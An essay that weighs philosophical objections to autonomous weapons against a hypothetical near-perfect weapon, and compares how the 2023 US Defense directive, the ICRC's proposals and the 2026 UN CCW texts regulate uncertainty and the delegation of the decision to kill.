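Even if the law lets an army kill the crew of an enemy tank without considering what each member has done, it may be wrong to let a machine choose them as targets. Many people feel that it is wrong, but Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had trouble explaining why. Imagining a weapon that hardly ever makes mistakes can help show how much of the objection is about mistakes.

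Suppose engineers improve the tank-hunter until it attacks the wrong thing no more often than the best soldier would in the same place, and it holds fire whenever the evidence is too weak or civilians are too close. Suppose also that its target profile now includes enemy soldiers on foot, because several of the objections are about killing individual people. A commander still chooses the area and time limit, and the weapon still picks which soldiers or tanks to attack.

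This ideal weapon still makes mistakes, as even the best soldier does. It holds fire only because of doubt or danger to civilians. If it also held fire whenever mercy would be the better choice, the thought experiment would assume away one of the objections it is meant to test. No such weapon exists. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes a similar assumption for the sake of argument, but finds it hard to see how a machine could ever judge whether a person is a combatant.

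### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow argues that using highly autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be blamed for what they do. His first premise is that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers this the least an army owes its enemies, and thinks that killing them without it treats them "like vermin". In his view, their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why.

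Sparrow's second premise is that no one can fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they don't control what it learns later. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander gave the order but did not control the weapon's choice, so punishing the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. He sees a similar problem with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers do not control them but too young to answer for what they do.

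Sparrow's main example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they want to surrender but has its own reasons for killing them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for destroyed robots. The ideal weapon would practically never do this, because the best soldier wouldn't. The remaining deaths would be those the commander intended and those caused by an occasional honest mistake.

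The second premise seems false for the intended deaths. A commander who sends the weapon to destroy enemy tanks can fairly be held responsible for the tanks it destroys. Errors are a harder case, but Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. He condemns weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible, and deaths for which nobody is responsible would be rare with the ideal weapon.

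Other philosophers reject the second premise even for less reliable weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility with the military chain of command. Leveringhaus argues that people who launch a weapon knowing that it may behave unexpectedly have chosen to put others at risk, and can be held responsible for that choice. He adds that states can pay compensation even when an individual acted alone, as the United States did after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage.

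If an officer volunteers to sign a "blank cheque", agreeing to take the blame for whatever the weapon does, blaming that officer is no longer unfair. The victims' relatives may still not be satisfied, since agreeing to take the blame for something is different from having done it. This matters less with the ideal weapon, because its commander can know roughly how often it errs, and a court can ask whether accepting that rate was reasonable. Sparrow's argument gets most of its force from machines that do terrible things nobody ordered, so it is largely about error, if "error" includes atrocities. It would still apply to a machine with aims of its own, but Sparrow himself compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

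### Human judgement and dignity

Peter Asaro argues that any system of justice that applies to human beings must rely on human reason. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, quote his conclusion that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." If killing in war has to be just in this sense, a program that matches images with a profile cannot make it just, however accurate the program is.

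Asaro's argument seems to suit a courtroom better than a battlefield. A defendant is entitled to a judge who considers the case, but a human gunner gives a tank crew no such hearing and may fire as soon as he recognises the tank. If that is enough human judgement, people exercised most of it earlier, when they decided whom the army could attack, and the ideal weapon's orders depend on the same judgement. Asaro needs to explain what the gunner's brief look adds beyond accuracy.

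Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He concluded that a human being must decide afresh each time, because otherwise the army may be treating the victim as an object. Greater accuracy doesn't affect either of his premises, that respect for a person's dignity requires whoever decides to kill him to recognise him as a human being, and that machines cannot do that.

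The usual reply is that armies already kill in equally impersonal ways. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that victims are nameless and faceless to a bomber crew at 25,000 feet. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks any submarine within range when a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Leveringhaus adds the example of a soldier who fires a mortar at an enemy position and kills whoever happens to be there. The victim dies because he is a combatant in the wrong place, as he would if a machine picked him from a group of three. Leveringhaus does not see why the machine's choice would violate the victim's dignity if the mortar does not.

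Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, thinks the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, but objects that they violate the respect armies owe to the humanity of their enemies, as Heller quotes him. In a reply with the same main title, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the supposed moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), questions the common idea that a weapon is evil in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully. Even anti-personnel mines, he notes, can be used lawfully to protect a base from behind a marked fence. His objection therefore doesn't depend on the machine hitting the wrong people. But he concedes, in a passage Heller cites, that the officer who releases the weapon might have the relationship with its victims that respect requires, even without knowing who they will be.

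The comparison with older weapons could show that those weapons are objectionable too, rather than that autonomous weapons are acceptable. Leveringhaus says that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity or none do, and a pacifist could accept that all of them do. Heller shows that states have long tolerated impersonal killing, but their tolerance does not make it respectful. His examples also differ from one another. In the shelling example, somebody decided to attack that position at that moment, so a human being made the fresh decision that Heyns requires. Nobody makes such a decision when the ideal weapon finds its third soldier after twenty-five minutes. The torpedo and the CAPTOR mine are closer comparisons because they also search for their targets, but an opponent of delegation can object to them for the same reason.

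Some critics focus on how victims feel. Ozlem Ulgen, whom Heller discusses, cites data from Yemen to argue that people suffer more when machines target them. Heller replies that the data concern drones with human pilots, and that someone hit from a distance can't tell whether a person or a program selected him. Some victims might even prefer a machine, because pleading with someone who could show pity but won't is an added torment. Heller is probably right about fear. But people can be wronged without knowing it, as when someone secretly reads their letters, so his reply does not settle whether the killing is disrespectful.

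Other writers hold that someone who kills must bear the psychological burden of killing or risk their own life. The ideal weapon does neither, but the same is often true of people who kill remotely. Heller cites a drone pilot who compared killing people to "squashing an ant". The commander who launches the ideal weapon may well feel the burden. A duty to risk one's life would oblige armies to expose their own soldiers to avoidable danger. Neither objection depends on the weapon making mistakes, but both seem weaker than Heyns's.

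Improving the weapon does not weaken the argument from dignity. The argument's main difficulty is that it also implies that a good deal of ordinary warfare is wrong, and most people who use it do not want to accept that conclusion.

### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have offered two arguments, both of which Robillard rejects. One is that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a complete set of rules, so a programmed weapon would make errors in situations its programmers had not foreseen. The thought experiment removes this objection by assuming that the weapon gets these cases right, but the argument is still a reason to doubt that anybody could build such a weapon.

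Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another argument, which applies even to the ideal weapon. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) summarises it as the claim that machines that make moral decisions as well as people do would still be wrong to use, because they cannot act for the right reasons. A racist might join the army to kill members of a group he hates. Even if the war is just, he obeys every rule and he attacks only lawful targets, most people would be uneasy about sending him, which suggests that a soldier's reasons matter as well as his results. A machine has no reasons at all, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that this also counts against using it.

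But having no reasons for killing is different from having bad ones. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, quoted by Heller, notes that the machine would kill without racial or religious prejudice. Bullets have no reasons either, and this troubles no one because the person who fires them has reasons. Simpson, like Robillard, rejects the argument that autonomous weapons are wrong because they kill without reasons.

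A defender of the argument could answer that a bullet does not choose its victim, so the shooter's reasons cover the whole act. Whether a commander's reasons cover everything the ideal weapon does depends on the target. If the weapon destroys the tank by the stream, the commander's reason for destroying it, that it is an enemy tank, applies equally to all twelve tanks in the square. But whether anyone may kill several men loading a lorry at night depends on who they are, and a commander who has never heard of them cannot have a reason based on that. The argument is therefore much weaker in a tank battle but keeps some force where each killing needs its own justification.

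Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection. They discuss an improved landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, and grant that it would be better at sparing civilians than an ordinary mine. Their objection applies to the improved mine because it would choose its victims without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which does not choose. It is odd that a mine should acquire a moral fault through a change that spares civilians, and this suggests that the fault is fairly small.

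### The freedom not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer used the story to discuss soldiers who spared enemies they could lawfully have killed. Shany and Shereshevsky use it in their argument against autonomous weapons.

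The ideal weapon would have shot the man. He was an enemy soldier in full view, and nothing in the story suggests civilians were nearby. Handling uncertainty better would not have saved him, because there was no uncertainty about who he was. The case shows, perhaps more clearly than any involving tanks and excavators, that a weapon can handle doubt well and still lack something many people value in a human decision.

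Leveringhaus bases his own objection on soldiers' ability to refuse to fire, even under orders. Refusing is sometimes better, because pity and mercy can be good reasons for sparing people who have no right to be spared. An autonomous weapon carries out its programme once nobody can intervene. Replacing the soldier with the weapon therefore loses something of value, although it does not violate the victim's rights.

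The law of war permits attacks on enemy soldiers but never requires them, and armies usually attack only some of the people they could. Heyns wrote of moments when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful". Shany and Shereshevsky worry that autonomous weapons would instead attack every lawful target, all the time. They also think human dignity includes feeling that one's fate is still open. A soldier can hope that an enemy soldier won't fire, but can't hope for that from a machine whose response is fixed. They accept for the sake of argument that the weapons are more accurate than people, so their objection is meant to apply even to an ideal weapon.

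Whether the weapon attacks every lawful target depends on its orders. A commander can tell it to destroy one tank and stop, or to ignore anyone moving away from the front. People then still decide which lawful targets to attack. But someone writing a target profile could hardly have anticipated Orwell's reason for not shooting, which was that the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers as he ran. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their argument would weaken if engineers could build a weapon that imitated human restraint, though programmers would have determined that restraint too.

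Their point about hope is less convincing. They value the chance that a soldier will hold fire, even on a "sheer whim". A weapon programmed to spare one soldier in twenty at random would offer a similar chance, but few people would call it humane. The important thing seems to be that somebody can see the target and respond to him. This is close to what Heyns wanted, so the two arguments may depend on the same idea.

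Heller replies to the argument from mercy that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. The best soldiers would not do that, but no army consists only of them. Mercy may also harm others. Orwell presumed that the man he spared was carrying a message to an officer, and such a message could have led to deaths on Orwell's own side.

Modern weapons already make it hard to change one's mind. Leveringhaus answers that even the crew of a high-flying bomber has to decide whether to release the bomb. He accepts that existing weapons that give an operator almost no real chance to intervene are more troubling than people usually think.

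The objection that autonomous weapons remove the chance of mercy still applies in full if the machine handles doubt well, but it is more modest than the others. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify losing that chance, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky likewise say that their argument might be outweighed if the weapons considerably reduced harm, but neither they nor Leveringhaus give a number for how large the benefit would have to be.

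### If the weapon harmed fewer civilians

By assumption, the ideal weapon is as good as the best soldier, so it is better than most of the soldiers it would replace. If ordinary soldiers would wrongly hit civilians in 30 of 1,000 attacks and the best soldiers in 10, using the weapon instead of ordinary soldiers would prevent 20 wrongful attacks. An army that refused to use it would have to explain to those killed in these attacks, or to their families, why some other value mattered more.

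Many defenders of autonomous weapons would accept less accuracy than this. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Ronald Arkin wants his robots to behave better than the average human soldier. He relies mainly on a US Army study from the Iraq War, in which soldiers admitted war crimes, said they had seen others go unreported, and often did not know what a war crime was. Heller likewise argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and thinks rationally under fire. Fatigue, fear and anger impair real soldiers' perception and judgement.

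The argument for the weapon is that armies should pursue a legitimate aim by the means that harms the fewest civilians, and the ideal weapon would harm fewer civilians than human soldiers would. On this argument, the remaining objections are mostly about how the army treats enemy soldiers, whom it may kill anyway. Refusing the weapon for their sake would mean more civilian deaths. Heller thinks a state able to reduce civilian deaths in this way would be legally obliged to use the weapon, under the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

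Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, says that killing fewer civilians than human troops would create a strong case for the weapons, whatever other ethical concerns they raise. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider a war in which the weapons would cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000, and say that this might very well override their objection. But Amoroso and colleagues, in a 2018 report Heller quotes, hold that no future improvement in the technology could override the demands of human dignity. Heller says that nobody can refute such a view, only accept or reject its premises. The view is consistent but very hard to accept, because in the example above it would mean 9,000 more civilian deaths.

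One can also support developing the weapons without wanting to use them yet. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that they should not be banned, "at least not now", and that research should continue. It sets aside cost, arms races and military strength, and does not claim that using the weapons would be right all things considered. This position is easier to defend than support for their use, since nobody can know how accurate the weapons could become without research.

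At least one objection becomes stronger as the weapon improves. Governments may be more willing to start wars if fewer people die in them. Suppose the weapon halves civilian deaths in each war, but states fight two and a half times as many wars. Total civilian deaths would rise by a quarter, even though the weapon worked perfectly every time. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but notes that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. Leveringhaus replies that it is hard to know whether a weapon causes wars, and that some additional wars might be just. Both replies are reasonable, but neither would reassure civilians in a country that a better-armed neighbour is now more willing to attack.

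### What defenders must show about real weapons

The case for the ideal weapon applies to a real one only if the real one harms fewer civilians where an army intends to use it. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. As evidence that machines can recognise uniforms, he cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. That is about as accurate as people, but it still means about one mistake in nineteen. Product photographs also show clothes that nobody is trying to hide, and programs that identify vehicles in radar images have failed badly when the ground behind the vehicle was unfamiliar.

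Defenders also need to compare the autonomous weapon with an arrangement in which a person chooses each target and equally good software can veto mistakes. They often compare it only with soldiers relying on their own eyes and judgement. If the person and software together harmed no more civilians than the autonomous weapon, accuracy would be no reason to let the machine choose. The remaining reasons would be speed, broken radio links and a shortage of operators, which matter a great deal against incoming missiles but less when the target is a parked tank. However, people sometimes overrule good advice, as the West Point cadets often did. If operators made the results worse, there would be a humanitarian case for leaving them out. Tests would have to compare soldiers alone, soldiers with the software and the autonomous weapon under the same conditions.

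A lower error rate per attack may not reduce the total number of wrongful attacks, because armies may attack more often. Leveringhaus mentions the hypothesis that precise weapons have made armies reckless, because armies trust the technology enough to use it in crowded cities. If the ideal weapon makes ten wrongful attacks per 1,000 and ordinary soldiers make 30, an army that carries out 4,000 attacks with the weapon instead of 1,000 with soldiers will make 40 wrongful attacks instead of 30.

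Someone must also be able to switch the weapon off. Leveringhaus asks how an operator would regain control of an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas after a war ends. He compares it to a landmine that stays ready for combat. An accurate submarine might never mistake a refugee boat for a warship, but it could still correctly identify an enemy warship and sink it the day after a ceasefire.

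### What people think

If most people object to autonomous weapons only because of mistakes, they should accept one that handles doubt well. A survey could test this by telling some respondents that a weapon makes fewer errors than soldiers and others that it makes the same number. It would separately vary whether a person approves each attack. If respondents objected to the weapon attacking without human approval even when told it made fewer errors, they would be objecting to something besides mistakes.

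*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the largest recent study of the subject, varied the human role and whether the technology was lethal, but not the error rate. It surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were not lethal, such as suggesting evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

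The last of these had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) Moving from human supervision to full autonomy also reduced support more when the use was lethal. People therefore seem to care especially about human involvement in killing, but in most of these countries the average respondent did not reject the autonomous system outright.

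Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together (standardised coefficient −0.02). People who objected in principle tended to support the fully autonomous lethal system less (−0.17), but the strongest predictor, even for that system, was whether people thought AI was good for society in general (0.74). The question about that system described it as defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that people who object in principle would have opposed an offensive one more strongly.

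These results do not show how many people would accept the ideal weapon. Respondents were not told how often the defence system made mistakes, so some may have given it a low rating because they imagined it killing civilians. Earlier research that Jungherr and colleagues cite found that some people objected on moral grounds and others because of the consequences they expected.

Surveys of this kind measure opinion and cannot settle the moral question. Public opinion may determine whether a government can use these weapons, and a legislature has good reason to consider it. But Heyns could still be right about what an army owes the soldiers it kills even if nine people in ten accepted the ideal weapon, and an equally large majority that rejected it would still owe an explanation to the civilians the weapon would have spared.

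## What existing and proposed rules regulate

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its written policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The directive binds only the American military, and the Department can change it or waive parts of it. But it is in force, while the international proposals are still drafts.

### Stop, or ask

The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to terminate the engagement or obtain operator input if it cannot stay within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. The tank-hunter would have to do one of these if it was still searching when its forty minutes ran out, or if a strong wind carried it outside its square of countryside.

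Now suppose that in the twentieth minute the weapon finds a tank in the open, returns a score of 0.99 and dives. It has stayed within every limit and so fully met the requirement, but it has also selected its own target. The requirement governs what a weapon does when something goes wrong and doesn't address who selects the target when the weapon works as intended.

Even its limit on acting under uncertainty depends on the commander's orders. If the commander required 0.95 confidence, the weapon would have to stop or ask about the vehicle under the trees, where its confidence is 0.6, but if the commander accepted 0.5, attacking would be consistent with the commander's intentions.

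The 2012 wording from the Department of Defense differs in several places.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing and training must provide | They must "ensure" this behaviour | "Sufficient confidence" in it |
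| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft must not pick new targets | No separate clause |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | May select targets other than humans | May select "materiel targets" |

The small change from "seek" to "obtain" is useful because the 2012 wording, read literally, would let a weapon request input, get no answer because of jamming, and continue. The 2023 wording requires it to receive an answer first. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" weakens the requirement, but it is probably more realistic, since testing cannot ensure how a weapon will behave in conditions where it has not been tested.

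The lost-link clause, now removed, dealt with both uncertainty and the delegation of the decision to kill. When a broken link left information missing, the clause limited what the drone had authority to attack. The drone could fly on to the vehicle its operator had chosen, but it could not switch to a similar one in the next yard.

Dropping the clause probably changed less than it seems to. Under both versions, designers who want a drone to pick new targets after losing contact can ask senior officials for approval. Such a drone has a mode in which it works as an autonomous weapon, and the 2023 version normally requires those officials to review it for that reason alone. But engineers can follow an explicit design rule more easily than a definition, and drones in Ukraine now face jamming every day.

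### Permission to delegate

Both versions require a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". This requirement applies to the design and doesn't require anyone to look at a particular target.

An addition in 2023 makes this clearer by requiring senior reviewers to check, before a weapon enters formal development, that its design allows such judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". Planning comes before launch, so the addition supports Horowitz's view that people can exercise all the necessary judgment by then. The commander of the tank-hunter could satisfy the requirement by studying the square, learning about the quarry and choosing a sensible threshold. The commander would then have judged when the weapon might be wrong and what kind of thing it should attack, without choosing a particular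 vehicle.

The directive governs authority through its senior review. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials approve a type of weapon for an intended kind of use, so they decide whether a machine may select targets at all. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended targets or expected environment change substantially.

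This requires an army to get permission to delegate the decision to kill, but doesn't limit how much it can delegate. No clause forbids a weapon that searches for soldiers on foot, though it would need the same signatures as the tank-hunter. Most of the checks officials must make concern possible mistakes. They cover, for example, test results, resistance to tampering, and whether the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets".

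The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver clause doesn't, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

Operator-supervised systems are exempt from the senior review if they select materiel targets to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack. Since 2023, the exemption has also covered systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. "Materiel" means equipment, which can have people in it. A Patriot battery that mistakes a crewed jet for a missile and shoots it down has attacked materiel in this sense, even though it kills the pilot.

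The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". The threshold rule is based on the same trade-off between avoiding unintended engagements and still being able to engage targets. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not state any.

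The June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for revising the directive, a period that ended in September at the latest, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 clauses. If it has, it matters whether the new text still requires a weapon outside its limits to stop or get operator input, and whether it still requires senior review of every weapon that picks its own targets. Requiring approval for fewer weapons would widen delegation even if every testing clause remained.

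### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to set limits on all others.

The prohibition on unpredictable weapons addresses the commander's uncertainty more than the machine's. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a draft clause that would prohibit using weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The clause would allow an anti-tank weapon that reliably distinguishes tanks from excavators, over ground its users know well, even though the weapon would still select which of twelve tanks to attack.

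The second prohibition, which concerns authority, is the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and on any whose target profile represents a person. The quoted wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would apply "in all circumstances", so no confidence score would make such a weapon acceptable.

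Yet the reasons in the working paper are mostly about error and misuse. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. If those were the only reasons, the ban might not need to cover a much better machine that was securely guarded. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post the ICRC published on 3 December to argue for the ban, states a principle in its title. A rule can rest on both kinds of reason, but if the machines improve, the two would support different rules, and negotiators would have to say which reason the ban rests on.

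The ban also does not fully apply the principle. Under the proposed wording, it depends on what the sensors look for, not on who is killed. A tank usually has several people inside, but its profile represents a vehicle, so the ban would not cover the tank-hunter, which could still select which crew to kill. This distinction has a practical justification, since a tank is far easier to recognise than a fighter without a uniform, and a tank crew can't easily be mistaken for farmers. But that justification is about doubt over the target, and anyone who accepts Heyns's argument from dignity would still have to ask why the ban protects an infantryman and not a tank driver.

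For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would first limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a lawful target only while it is used for troops, and a weapon might not detect the change. The limit is almost entirely a response to uncertainty. It makes each match more likely to be lawful, but the machine still does the matching.

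Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended limits on duration, geographical area and scale of use. These limits affect both questions. Suppose the twelve tanks are spread evenly over the tank-hunter's 100 square kilometres. If the commander cuts the search area to 25 square kilometres away from the quarry, the weapon will find about three tanks and probably no excavators. Mistakes become less likely, and the machine chooses among three crews instead of twelve. A shorter flight mainly keeps the commander's information current, because less can change in ten minutes than in forty. A cap of one strike per launch limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't determine which vehicle the weapon strikes.

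### The UN text

The expert group in Geneva negotiated its text through several drafts, and the clauses fall into roughly four kinds.

Some proposed rules repeat existing law. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would forbid attacks on civilians with these weapons. It would also bar states from acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. These clauses regulate results, whether a person or a machine selects the target.

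Other rules address uncertainty. The July 2026 draft, as the ICRC describes it, called for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. Shaya's radar network did much worse on unfamiliar ground, which supports testing in varied conditions. In January, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the chair had deleted a duty to make the weapons' effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July, the draft included a paragraph with those four requirements.

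A further group of clauses covers responsibility and accountability, which matter after a strike more than before it.

Only paragraph 36, on human control, might govern authority to select targets. The July draft required human judgment and control. During the last week, delegations argued about changing this to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment, so the control could conceivably be technical. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate insisted on keeping the idea of human control, because otherwise it would be hard to establish who was legally responsible for a violation.

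The adopted report seems to use the new order. After the group adopted it on 4 September, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to the committee preparing the review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, the American delegate praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment", and the Italian delegate said people could exercise them "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, the tank-hunter's commander had it after drawing the square and setting the time limit. Türkiye's delegate gave a similar reading just before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the delegate said the text requires no constant, direct control and allows autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised.

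So paragraph 36 bears on both questions but doesn't specify how much control is required. Human Rights Watch had wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. That would have been a rule about authority, but its scope would still have depended on whether setting up the search in advance counts as control.

Several states said that the final text was weaker than the drafts. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. In the same United Nations transcript, the French delegate listed matters still missing from the text, of which the most relevant here is limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. When a weapon can change its own threshold, or its own estimate of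 the harm from a mistake, its handling of uncertainty becomes part of the decision to kill. A clause limiting such changes would have governed both the handling of uncertainty and the delegation of that decision.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

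The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their review conference in Geneva on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that they instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide after the drafting is done whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

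The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. The delegate asked for subgroups on legal and technical issues, voluntary exchanges about national practice, and a mandate of several years, which the group received.

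Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. In September its delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions. The delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol. Many states on this side favour a two-tier approach. *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a working paper on behalf of 44 states, describes this as prohibiting some types of autonomous weapon and restricting the design and use of others. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was going to repeat the last ten years.

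Counts of the states that want a treaty vary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count of 98 midway through the conference, but Jurist describes those states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument since its monitoring began. It found 76 willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, though some of those had not yet said that they wanted the result to be binding. The convention works by consensus, so none of these levels of support would be enough for it to adopt a treaty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, notes that the reluctant countries include those that have the technology.

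The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the compromise, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Both descriptions seem fair, because the group has moved from collecting elements to drafting an instrument, which it had no mandate to do before, but a state that wants no binding rules has given up nothing so far.

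### What each rule would leave out

The differences show up best when the same rules meet different weapons.

| Weapon | US directive of 2023 | Red Cross proposals | UN text of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles near a ship | Allowed without senior review | Allowed within limits | Allowed with general safeguards |
| Tank-hunter over empty country | Allowed after senior review | Allowed within limits | Allowed with general safeguards |
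| The same aircraft hunting soldiers on foot | Allowed after senior review | Banned | No specific ban |
| Drone flying on, without a link, to its operator's target | Must stop or ask if it cannot keep to its limits | Not covered | Not covered |

The American directive addresses uncertainty but leaves authority over autonomous weapons to officials. If other countries voluntarily copied it, their weapons might make fewer mistakes, but their generals could still let machines choose which soldiers to attack. Because adoption would be voluntary, a country could also copy only the parts it found convenient without breaking a commitment.

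Russia's approach adds no rules on handling uncertainty or on delegating the decision to kill. The existing duties to verify targets and to spare people whose status is in doubt would still apply. But Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether those duties allow a machine to complete the verification, and each army would decide that for itself.

If the treaty's supporters adopted the ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people, machines could still choose among crewed tanks, ships and aircraft, subject to limits. The UN text excludes weapons aimed at a specific target or group that people have picked, so its rules on testing and predictability do not cover the drone in the last row, or software that recommends targets to an officer. The American requirement to stop or ask also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so the directive regulates doubt in a wider range of weapons than the proposed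 treaty would. A state that joined the treaty and had no such directive would need its own rule for a drone that loses its link just as the crew of the chosen vehicle climb out to surrender.
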